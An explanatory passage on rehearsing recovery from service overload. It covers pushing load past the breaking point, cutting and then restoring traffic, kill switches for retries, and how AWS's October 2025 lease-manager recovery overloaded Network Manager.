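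Without practice, engineers don't know how far to cut traffic, whether a restart is safe, or which of their tools will still work. They have to move carefully, and the backlog can grow while they do. In Bronson and colleagues' example, it grows by 260 queries per second. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would add 156,000 queries, which the database would need almost nine minutes to process even if no new ones arrived.

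A recovery rehearsal is a load test that continues after the service has failed. Engineers push the load well beyond the breaking point, return it to normal and see whether the service recovers on its own. If it doesn't, they follow the written procedure, which might involve cutting traffic, discarding old work, restarting some servers and then restoring traffic in steps. They record how far they had to cut the load and how long each step took. Restoring traffic slowly gives caches time to refill. In October 2025, AWS took almost two and a half hours to remove its limits on EC2 requests.

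The procedure should also include a setting that lets engineers turn off retries immediately. This would save time during an outage, when, according to Google, fixing bad retry behaviour usually requires new code. Google also recommends rehearsing with the largest clients and testing what happens when a less important service never responds, since waiting for a response can do more damage than getting an error.

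Tests with real traffic are the most realistic, but they can harm users if the protections fail. Yanacek describes a cheaper method: keep the load on a test system constant and remove servers. This overloads the remaining servers but puts no extra load on the services they depend on, so it can miss bottlenecks in those services. A test of only one service can also miss how that service's recovery affects the next one. AWS's new tests cover the lease manager, but in October 2025 the lease manager's recovery overloaded Network Manager.
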